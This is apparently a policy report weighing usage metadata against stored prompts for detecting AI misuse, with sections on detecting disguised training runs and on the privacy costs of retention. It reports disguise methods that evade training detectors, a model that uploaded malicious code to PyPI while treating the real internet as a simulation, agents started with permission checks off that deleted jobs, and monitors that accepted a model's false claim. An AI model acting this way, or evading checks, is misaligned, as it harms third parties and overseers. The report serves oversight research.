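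A customer can disguise its workload. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy when tested on one family left out of its training, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Detection of those disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips.

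False alarms could still be a problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the samples that were not training. If one sample in a hundred were training, 10,000 samples would produce about 99 correct flags and 303 false ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Rahman and Tajdari also report perfect accuracy on new, undisguised work after training the classifier on all nine chip models, so the false-alarm rate in practice may be lower. An operator can also raise the threshold for a flag, but the classifier would then miss more training.

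The operator must also be able to trust the counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the machine's operating system, but a customer who rents a bare machine usually does, and could send the operator false readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. Using 930 five-second recordings, its classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

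Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the classifier caught at least 99% of training for every disguise except one, which hid small updates to a few parameters among long stretches of inference. It caught 48–88% of those, or at least 98% with an added check for a brief dip in power during the update. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would slow even a developer who evaded detection. But they used a single chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters, and an operator would have to fit and protect a probe on every chip it wanted to monitor.

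Measuring a whole building's power would be cheaper but much less reliable, because the meter registers the rhythm of power use, and other work can have the same rhythm as training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on five loads that were not training, and all five scored as training. One of them, ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular waves, scored 1.00 under every rule. A real training run whose chips did not work in step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 under two of the rules.

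*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the customer declares what it will run and a program learns the electrical pattern of that work, then flags anything that doesn't match. The program needs no examples of training or evasion. This might suit a machine-rental firm whose customers run the same work every day, though a customer who often changed its software would probably have to keep updating its declaration.

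None of these methods shows what a model is learning or what people ask it.

### What operators already hold, and how intrusive it is

A monthly total per account is enough for an invoice, but an operator needs the time of each request to notice that the request rates of fifty accounts rise and fall together. Boundless's published list of fields for each request does not include a network address, so those records alone would not reveal a shared address or a barred region. Reading nine hardware counters every second would produce 777,600 readings per chip per day, and nobody uses such readings for billing.

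Many operators keep addresses and card details, as their privacy policies state. But an operator that has a record today may have deleted it by the time an investigator wants to compare this month with last spring. If the operator keeps records longer for that purpose, or adds fields, it can't justify the additional data by its need to send bills.

An operator can learn new information by linking records it already holds. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers and to match others with executives' public profiles while investigating what it considered a serious abuse. The same method could identify the journalist or union organiser behind an account. Sharing records between companies, as the US agencies recommend, would make this easier and give more people access to the records.

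This kind of metadata analysis is usually still less intrusive than reading prompts. An operator that discovers 300 linked accounts has not learned what anyone wrote, and the search exposes much less about an innocent user than opening their conversations would. But the intrusion stays small only if the operator limits what it links, how long it keeps the records and who receives them.

### Two accounts with the same metadata

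Suppose a school opens an account for a biology class, and a small group of would-be attackers opens another. Both use the same model from the same city, pay by card, and send about 1,200 requests a week, mostly on weekday afternoons, with about 400 tokens in and 600 out per request. The operator cannot tell from these usage records which account belongs to students learning how viruses infect cells and which belongs to attackers who want to make a virus more dangerous.

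A better algorithm would not help. Let W stand for a weapons effort, B for a biology class and R for the usage records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives:

P(W | R) / P(B | R) = [P(R | W) / P(R | B)] × [P(W) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds, given the records, that the account belongs to a weapons effort rather than a biology class. If both kinds of user are equally likely to produce those records, the fraction in square brackets that contains R equals one, and the odds don't change. Because biology classes are far more common than weapons efforts, the operator would still conclude that the account probably belongs to a class, even after collecting another year of equally uninformative records.

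Distilling a model requires a great many outputs. A distiller can spread its requests over more accounts or slow down, but hiding this way takes extra time or money, as disguising a training run does. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge, by contrast, may need only a few good answers and can ask for them as slowly as a student would. Metadata is therefore most useful against misuse that depends on quantity or on who the user is, and least useful when the harm lies in the content of a single answer.

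Checking customers' identities might reveal that one account belongs to a school, but an attacker could work at a school too. To distinguish the requests themselves, the operator has to process their text, at least with an automated classifier as they pass through. If the operator keeps the classifier's result, it is keeping more than usage metadata.

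## What stored prompts and outputs add to misuse detection

An operator can screen the text of requests as they pass through and then delete it, so the case for storing prompts and outputs depends on what the operator can learn from old text that it could not have learned when the request came in.

### Screening without storage

Live screening is enough when a single request or file shows the harm. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example, because an operator can hash each uploaded file and check the hash against those of known images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier that detects new material produced 2,018. Neither method requires storing everyone's uploads. The operator has to keep only the images it reports, which OpenAI does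 even for customers with zero data retention.

Only 193 of the reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The count doesn't show whether these dangers are rarer or develop over many messages and so escape checks that look at one item at a time.

Four other tasks require a record that outlasts the request, though not always the text:

| Task | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|
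| Linking requests over time or across accounts | Metadata or derived signals, if the operator knows in advance what to look for |
| Reviewing a flag | The text of the flagged request, and often some of what came before it |
| Rescanning old traffic with a better classifier | All the text, because nobody knows which requests the old classifier missed |
| Reconstructing an incident | All the text from the account or system involved, which nobody can pick out beforehand |

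### Why both companies want to look across requests

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about who should hold stored text, but they give nearly the same reason for needing it. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. An attacker might get around them by testing the safeguards repeatedly, dividing the work among several accounts, or presenting it as routine research. OpenAI also worries about AI agents that keep going after the user has told them to stop. A check limited to the agent's latest action would miss that instruction.

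Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may show that the person is attempting an attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

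Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument and adds that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over different sessions and accounts. In a post quoted by The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave the simpler reason that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. Anthropic has also seen attackers use customers' stolen keys against the customers themselves. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but several attacks are a small basis for a rule that covers every customer of a model.

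The two companies had opposite commercial interests when they made this argument. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic wrote that it expected mandatory retention to be unpopular and to put some of its business at risk. OpenAI was trying to keep customers who wanted no retention at all, so it would have benefited from finding that single-request checks were enough. Their agreement is some evidence that the problem is real. Anthropic's option for customers to hold the stored text themselves entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

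The argument does not show that an operator must always keep the text. Usage metadata would be useless in Houze's example because it would show only two short requests on different days. But the operator could label the topics of each conversation as it happened and keep only the labels. A program could then flag an account if "software weakness", "remote access" and "avoiding detection" all appeared on it.

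Someone has to choose labels in advance, so the labels will miss an attack that nobody thought of. Labels also can't distinguish an attacker from a network administrator, because plenty of administrators ask about all three topics in a normal week. To tell the two apart, a person or a program has to see what each of them asked.

### How much an operator can do by counting flags

An invented example shows how much an operator gains by looking at more than one request. Suppose it has one million accounts, and each makes 100 requests a month. One hundred of the accounts are malicious, and 20 of each malicious account's requests are bad. Its classifier flags half of all bad requests and 0.1% of benign ones.

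If the operator suspended accounts after a single flag, it would catch every malicious account. But each innocent account has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag in a month (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so the operator would also suspend about 95,000 innocent accounts. Only about one suspension in 950 would be correct.

The operator could instead wait for several flags. If each of n requests has the same chance p of a flag, and the classifier's errors are independent of each other, the chance that an account gets at least k flags is:

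P(at least k flags) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of n. For an innocent account, n is 100 and p is 0.001. For a malicious account, n is 20 and p is 0.5. This n excludes the malicious account's benign requests, which hardly affect the result.

| Flags required | Innocent accounts suspended per month | Malicious accounts caught, out of 100 |
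|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 95,200 | 100 |
| 2 | About 4,600 | 100 |
| 3 | About 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 99 |

If the operator suspended accounts after five flags instead of one, it would suspend roughly one innocent account every 14 months and still catch about 99% of the malicious ones, using the same classifier.

The operator has not stored any prompts either. It needs a counter for each account that counts the requests the classifier flags. In a month with 100 million requests, the classifier would produce about 101,000 flags. The example therefore strongly supports keeping derived signals. It supports keeping text only if the counter fails in practice, and there are good reasons to expect that it sometimes will.

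### When the errors are not independent

In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because some innocent people routinely write about dangerous subjects. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to security researchers, and the classifier flags 10% of their benign requests. Its overall false-alarm rate can stay at 0.1% if it flags everyone else slightly less often. The five-flag rule would now suspend about 976 researchers along with the 99 malicious accounts, or about ten innocent accounts for each malicious one. A higher threshold would not separate the two groups, because a researcher and an attacker would each average ten flags a month.

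The classifier's misses can also cluster, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it will probably keep using that wording. If the classifier flags every bad request from half the attackers and none from the other half, it still flags half of all bad requests, but the five-flag rule catches 50 malicious accounts instead of 99. An attacker could also spread 20 bad requests over 20 accounts and rarely get more than one flag on any of them. The operator would have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card, before it could add up their flags.

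Someone has to read the flagged requests to separate the researchers from the attackers. These requests make up about a thousandth of the traffic in the example, and an operator could keep only their text, as AWS does for most OpenAI models. The reviewer would then have five flagged prompts but none of the ordinary ones around them, which may show that the user works for a security firm.

### Rescanning 133 million exchanges

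Flags don't help if the classifier was off or not good enough at the time. For eleven months between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often weakly.

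A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to go back to.

Anthropic had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them on the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

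About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose task was to provoke the model. Ordinary customers would produce a different mixture, but benign flags did cluster in this case.

This case is the clearest example of a task that requires stored text. Metadata does not show whether a contractor asked about pathogens, and there were no stored flags to check.

The rescan is weaker evidence for storing customers' text. The contractors were producing conversations for Anthropic's use, so keeping those conversations intruded much less on privacy than keeping a law firm's prompts would. The rescan also found no attack. This gave Anthropic some useful reassurance after an eleven-month gap, but that reassurance depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised any attack that was there.

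### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic ran a larger search after its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left Claude connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026 and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access.

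Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Ordinary usage metadata would not have revealed the incidents, because a model's token use is much the same whether it attacks a real company or a simulated one. A log of outgoing network connections might have shown that the tests had internet access, without anyone reading a transcript. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected or reviewed such logs. The logs would have helped to find the faulty setup, but they probably would not have shown what Claude did with its access.

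Live screening could have prevented most of this. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic had left such safeguards off, as is usual when testing a model's hacking ability. As with the contractors, the stored prompts and outputs were useful because there were no live checks.

### Reconstructing what happened

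Stored text also let Anthropic correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later changed the evidence at chosen points in the stored transcripts and reran the models from there.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. In the reruns, it behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. An experiment like this needs the exact text the model saw, so a summary or labels would not have been enough.

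In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Rud.is reports that Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this because it did not log the employee's AI use.

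These were Anthropic's own systems and staff. A customer may be able to reconstruct an incident at its own company from logs it keeps, such as the invocation log that AWS offers. Reconstruction requires the text of the prompts and outputs, but the operator doesn't have to hold it.

### Espionage, propaganda and stolen keys

The cases so far concern people and systems that worked for Anthropic, but its threat reports cover outsiders. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. Agents that attack many systems without a break produce heavy, steady traffic, so metadata might have drawn attention to the accounts. But a firm that uses AI agents to test its clients' security could produce the same traffic. An operator would need to see some of the content, or signals derived from it, to justify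 banning the attackers but not the firm.

By September 2026 this way of working had spread to criminals and lone activists, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic usually attributes a discovery to "internal investigations" or "internal detections" without specifying the records it used, so readers can only infer whether metadata would have been enough.

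Usage metadata alone probably would not have been enough to detect a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. In usage records, this cycle would look like a programmer fixing a stubborn bug.

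Metadata should be more useful against stolen keys, but it has limits there too. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers for the whole campaign. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The campaign breached at least 14 of its 42 targets. Separately, an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. An unfamiliar network address might expose such a thief. If it doesn't, the content might, because a retailer, for example, has no obvious reason to write attacks on political websites. These cases are a better argument for retention than most because the check benefits the innocent customer.

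In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The requests were so regular that metadata might well have been enough to link the accounts and ban them for evading usage limits. Metadata would not have shown that the news was fake, which the person running the scheme had admitted in writing.

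Metadata would have been misleading for three Iranian accounts. Their users hid their location with private networks and foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude. Anthropic used these details, along with public sources and official branding on documents, to connect the accounts to Iranian state propaganda bodies.

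Some of Anthropic's investigations began with outside tips. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about a user in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban. After a tip, stored text lets the operator check what an account has already done. Without it, the operator can only watch what the account does next, and the user may already have finished the work that prompted the tip.

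These cases show little about the most disputed policy, compulsory retention for customers whose content was not previously retained. All but one involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which that policy does not cover, and the exception was a case of distillation. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans before the policy. The threat report is evidence that retained text helps investigate misuse, but an operator might catch many of the same people without extending retention to hospitals and banks. The report also covers only selected, notable successes and gives no estimate of the misuse Anthropic missed.

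### If nobody reads the stored text

Critics point out that Anthropic had transcripts of its models' attacks but did not notice the attacks for months. The earliest of the first three incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months. Casar notes that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and he sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went unnoticed even longer, until August.

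In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) also questions Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal badly misbehaving models, asking, "So, are you sure you would notice?" According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitor sampled only 0.2% of the category of internal traffic in which all the incidents occurred.

Customers' traffic has produced similar lapses. Anthropic found that Claude had helped one Chinese security operation across many sessions without any intervention.

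*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic responded by extending its monitoring of stored transcripts to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. Monitoring on this scale is affordable only because the review is automated. But automated review can miss an attack even when it covers every transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

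A late search still has some value. Anthropic's search came far too late to stop the attacks, but because it had kept the transcripts, it could notify the companies that its models had attacked. An operator that stores everyone's text and scans only a five-hundredth of it takes on nearly all the privacy risk of retention for a small part of the benefit. If it justifies storing the text as a safety measure, it should be able to show how much it scans and how soon.

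### If nobody acts, or the attacker leaves

Detection also fails if the operator does not act on what it finds. In 2025, OpenAI detected and banned the account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. It did not tell the police about the account until after the attack. Storing more text for longer would not have changed this, because OpenAI had already found the account, and whether it called the police depended on its threshold for doing so.

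Stored text is still useful despite this case, because whoever decides whether to call the police needs to read the conversation. A novelist's writing could trigger a flag for violence, so the flag alone would be a poor reason to send officers to someone's home.

A determined user can also move to a model that no operator monitors. A consultant who appears to have worked for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further design work with Claude, but the platform kept running because it uses AI models on local machines.

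The value of stored prompts for detecting misuse depends on how much better hosted models are than downloadable ones. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and tried more than a dozen routes without success. That person evidently didn't think a downloaded model was good enough. Someone who can do the same work on a downloaded model has no reason to risk using a hosted one, and will leave no prompts with any operator. If they rent machines to run the model, the rental firm will have only their usage records.

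## What stored prompts expose users to

The privacy argument against storing prompts is that they contain unusually intimate and confidential material, which can leak, end up in court or be used for a new purpose, and that people who know this may change what they ask. Critics can dispute each of these claims, and some also argue that stored text harms no one unless somebody reads it.

### What people tell a chatbot

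In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters to partners, ask about their immigration status, manage their money, develop trading strategies and investigate news stories. OpenAI had good reason to stress how private the conversations were, because it was trying to avoid giving them to its opponents in a lawsuit. But it told the court that its opponents agreed that the conversations included sensitive and even legally privileged material.

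A prompt also tends to contain more information than a web search on the same subject. Someone who wants shorter shifts for a sick parent might type five words into a search engine, but the woman in the earlier example gave the letter-writing app her father's name, his employer and a letter from his neurologist.

People send many private prompts, even if most prompts are dull. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts and put only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share is roughly 340 million messages weekly. Other categories also contain private material, since a request to polish a letter about a divorce counts as writing.

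### Leaks

In January 2025 the security company Wiz looked at the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could query from a browser without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and plain-text chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

The table was a log of activity inside DeepSeek's systems, the kind engineers use to find faults. An operator could delete every saved conversation on time and still have copies in such a log. The entries went back only to 6 January, less than four weeks before Fortune (2025) reported the discovery. DeepSeek's users were lucky that Wiz looked when it did, although Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming stories. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first.

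Later exposures had other causes. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, because Grok's "share" button created public web pages. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had accessed hundreds of millions of messages from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. The app's maker had left its own database open, so the messages would have leaked even if those companies had deleted every prompt.

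These cases show that chat logs do leak, but they are weak evidence about how often a large, careful operator would lose them. A shorter retention window limits how much a leak can expose. If traffic is steady, a thief who copies everything gets about 24 times as much text from an operator with a two-year window as from one with a 30-day window.

### A court order to stop deleting

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would set those chats aside without an order.

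On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, reasoning that would make a user's wish to delete a chat a reason to keep it.

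The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. The court also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, although OpenAI does store conversations on that plan. Unlike customers with zero data retention, Enterprise customers could not have been sure in advance that they would be excluded.

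The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to listed web domains, mostly small news sites.

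### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to see conversations, first proposing a sample of 1.4 billion and eventually agreeing to 20 million. OpenAI began to retrieve the sample from the billions of conversations it held in compressed, offline storage. It then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. OpenAI reported that the publishers themselves estimated these at 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

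For the rest, OpenAI proposed that the parties use "non-content metadata like classifiers". These are derived signals under this report's definitions, and the publishers could have used them to measure what people do with ChatGPT without reading the conversations.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that those without copied articles were relevant too, because they bore on OpenAI's defence. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretap recordings. Stein replied that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose calls the government records, had submitted their words voluntarily, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

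In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to remove identifying details. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the order. These logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

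The court answered the privacy objection mainly by saying that OpenAI would remove identifying details first. OpenAI replied that this process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but is not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone on their own. Even if it worked perfectly on the Parkinson's letter, a lawyer could still read about a parent's illness and the shifts he could no longer manage, and someone who knew the family might recognise them.

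OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* also describes tight access controls, meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. A few lawyers and experts reading under such controls do much less harm than a public leak. But the users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object, so they depended on OpenAI to object for them, and not every operator will. Anthropic volunteered a sample of five million records in a copyright suit by music publishers, and OpenAI points out that the court there never had to consider users' privacy.

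### What US investigators can demand

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American statute on police access to stored messages. Investigators can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to get basic records such as a customer's name, payment details and connection times. They need a court order for more detailed records that don't include content. For content, they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The act therefore makes usage metadata easier to obtain than prompts. Congress wrote it long before chatbots, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits them.

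OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests:

| Operator and period | Requests for non-content records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in eighteen months, from the 13 it counted in late 2024 to the 146 reported in its *Trust & transparency*. The numbers are still very small for a company that says more than a billion people use its models each week. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts.

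But a small number of requests can grow quickly once investigators learn what a company holds. In 2016, Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The counts also leave out private lawsuits, and a single copyright case has already involved 20 million conversations.

Anthropic received seven other requests just to preserve data, from a total of 29 accounts, while investigators sought legal authority to see it. American law allows such requests for 90 days at a time. An operator can do this kind of targeted retention without storing everyone's text, but it can't recover anything it has already deleted.

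In 2025 Forbes found what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) links the warrant to a long investigation of child abuse websites. A suspected administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT, and investigators asked OpenAI who had written the prompts. The prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the crimes, according to Gizmodo, but even a harmless conversation can help to identify its author. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2026). Courts seal many warrants, so the few that have become public may not be typical.

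In the first case, a judge had approved the search, and most people would want the police to succeed in a case like it. The cases are better evidence that prompts help investigators than that investigators abuse them.

### Whether the Constitution protects prompts

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but for decades it gave little protection to records held by companies. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that telephone users had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled because they had voluntarily given them to the phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would deny Fourth Amendment protection to everything people type into a chatbot.

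Later courts limited the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to get the content of emails from a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to seven days of phone location records. The Court thought these records revealed too much about a person's life to treat them like dialled numbers, even though they contain no one's words.

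The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's movements from Location History, a Google service that logs a phone's position roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that the man had chosen to turn the service on. The Court rejected both arguments and left a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3.

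*Chatrie* concerned location data, but much of its reasoning also applies to prompts. Justice Elena Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. She also wrote that people do not give up their privacy merely by doing ordinary things on their phones. Asking a chatbot for advice is now one of those things. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the ruling would reach any sensitive personal information held by a third party, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*.

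Courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects stored prompts. Before *Chatrie*, the law firm Perkins Coie said it was an open question how the amendment applied to chatbot conversations. Pennsylvania's highest court had held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in Google searches, which the lawyer William Fallon considers an aggressive use of the third-party doctrine. After *Chatrie*, prompts probably have constitutional protection. Protection for usage metadata is harder to predict, because a token count is more like a dialled number than a diary, but a year of times and network addresses might be more like the location records in *Carpenter*.

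The amendment also restrains only the government. It does nothing about leaks, and it did not keep ChatGPT conversations from the publishers' lawyers.

### New uses for old text

Google offered Location History so that people could look up a restaurant they had visited or the distance they had walked. Most users did not know that the police could use a warrant to search the data for everyone near a crime, a use Google had never intended. In July 2025 Google ended this use by moving the data from its central store onto users' own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants.

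Other uses are milder. Chatterji and colleagues' study used conversations that people had written for their own purposes, and classifiers sorted the messages without the researchers seeing them. Operators may also train new models on stored chats. OpenAI lets consumers turn this off and does not train on business customers' data by default. People can reasonably accept uses like these if they know about them, but when they agree, they can't know how operators will use their stored chats in the future.

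### Changed behaviour

The best-known studies of whether people censor themselves all rely on Edward Snowden's revelation in June 2013 that American intelligence agencies were monitoring internet use on a huge scale.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, over 32 months before and after the revelations. Penney fitted a line to the views before June 2013 and tested whether it broke:

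Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Y is the number of views in month t, t₀ is June 2013, ε is random variation, and D is 0 before the revelations and 1 after them. β₂ measures any sudden change in the number of views, and β₃ measures any change in the trend. Views had been rising, but they dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and then kept falling.

The drop is large, but total page views cannot show who stayed away or why. Interest in terrorism also depends on the news. Views of the Hamas article spiked during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012, inflating traffic for the earlier months, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article and still found a decline. Other groups of articles showed no comparable drop, so a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation, but a loss of interest in terrorism is harder to rule out.

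Marthews and Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to embarrass someone or get them into trouble with the American government, then tracked searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Because the index measures a term's relative popularity and doesn't track individuals, some people may have just switched to another search engine.

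Neither study involved chatbots or a company's routine storage. People are much more likely to notice a worldwide spying scandal than a retention clause in a contract, so an operator's 30-day log would probably have a weaker effect. ChatGPT also kept growing after newspapers reported the order to preserve deleted chats, but that doesn't rule out self-censorship, because someone can use a chatbot every day and still avoid mentioning a miscarriage.

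OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024. These requests show that many people want their data deleted, but not that they would have asked the AI different questions if they couldn't delete it.

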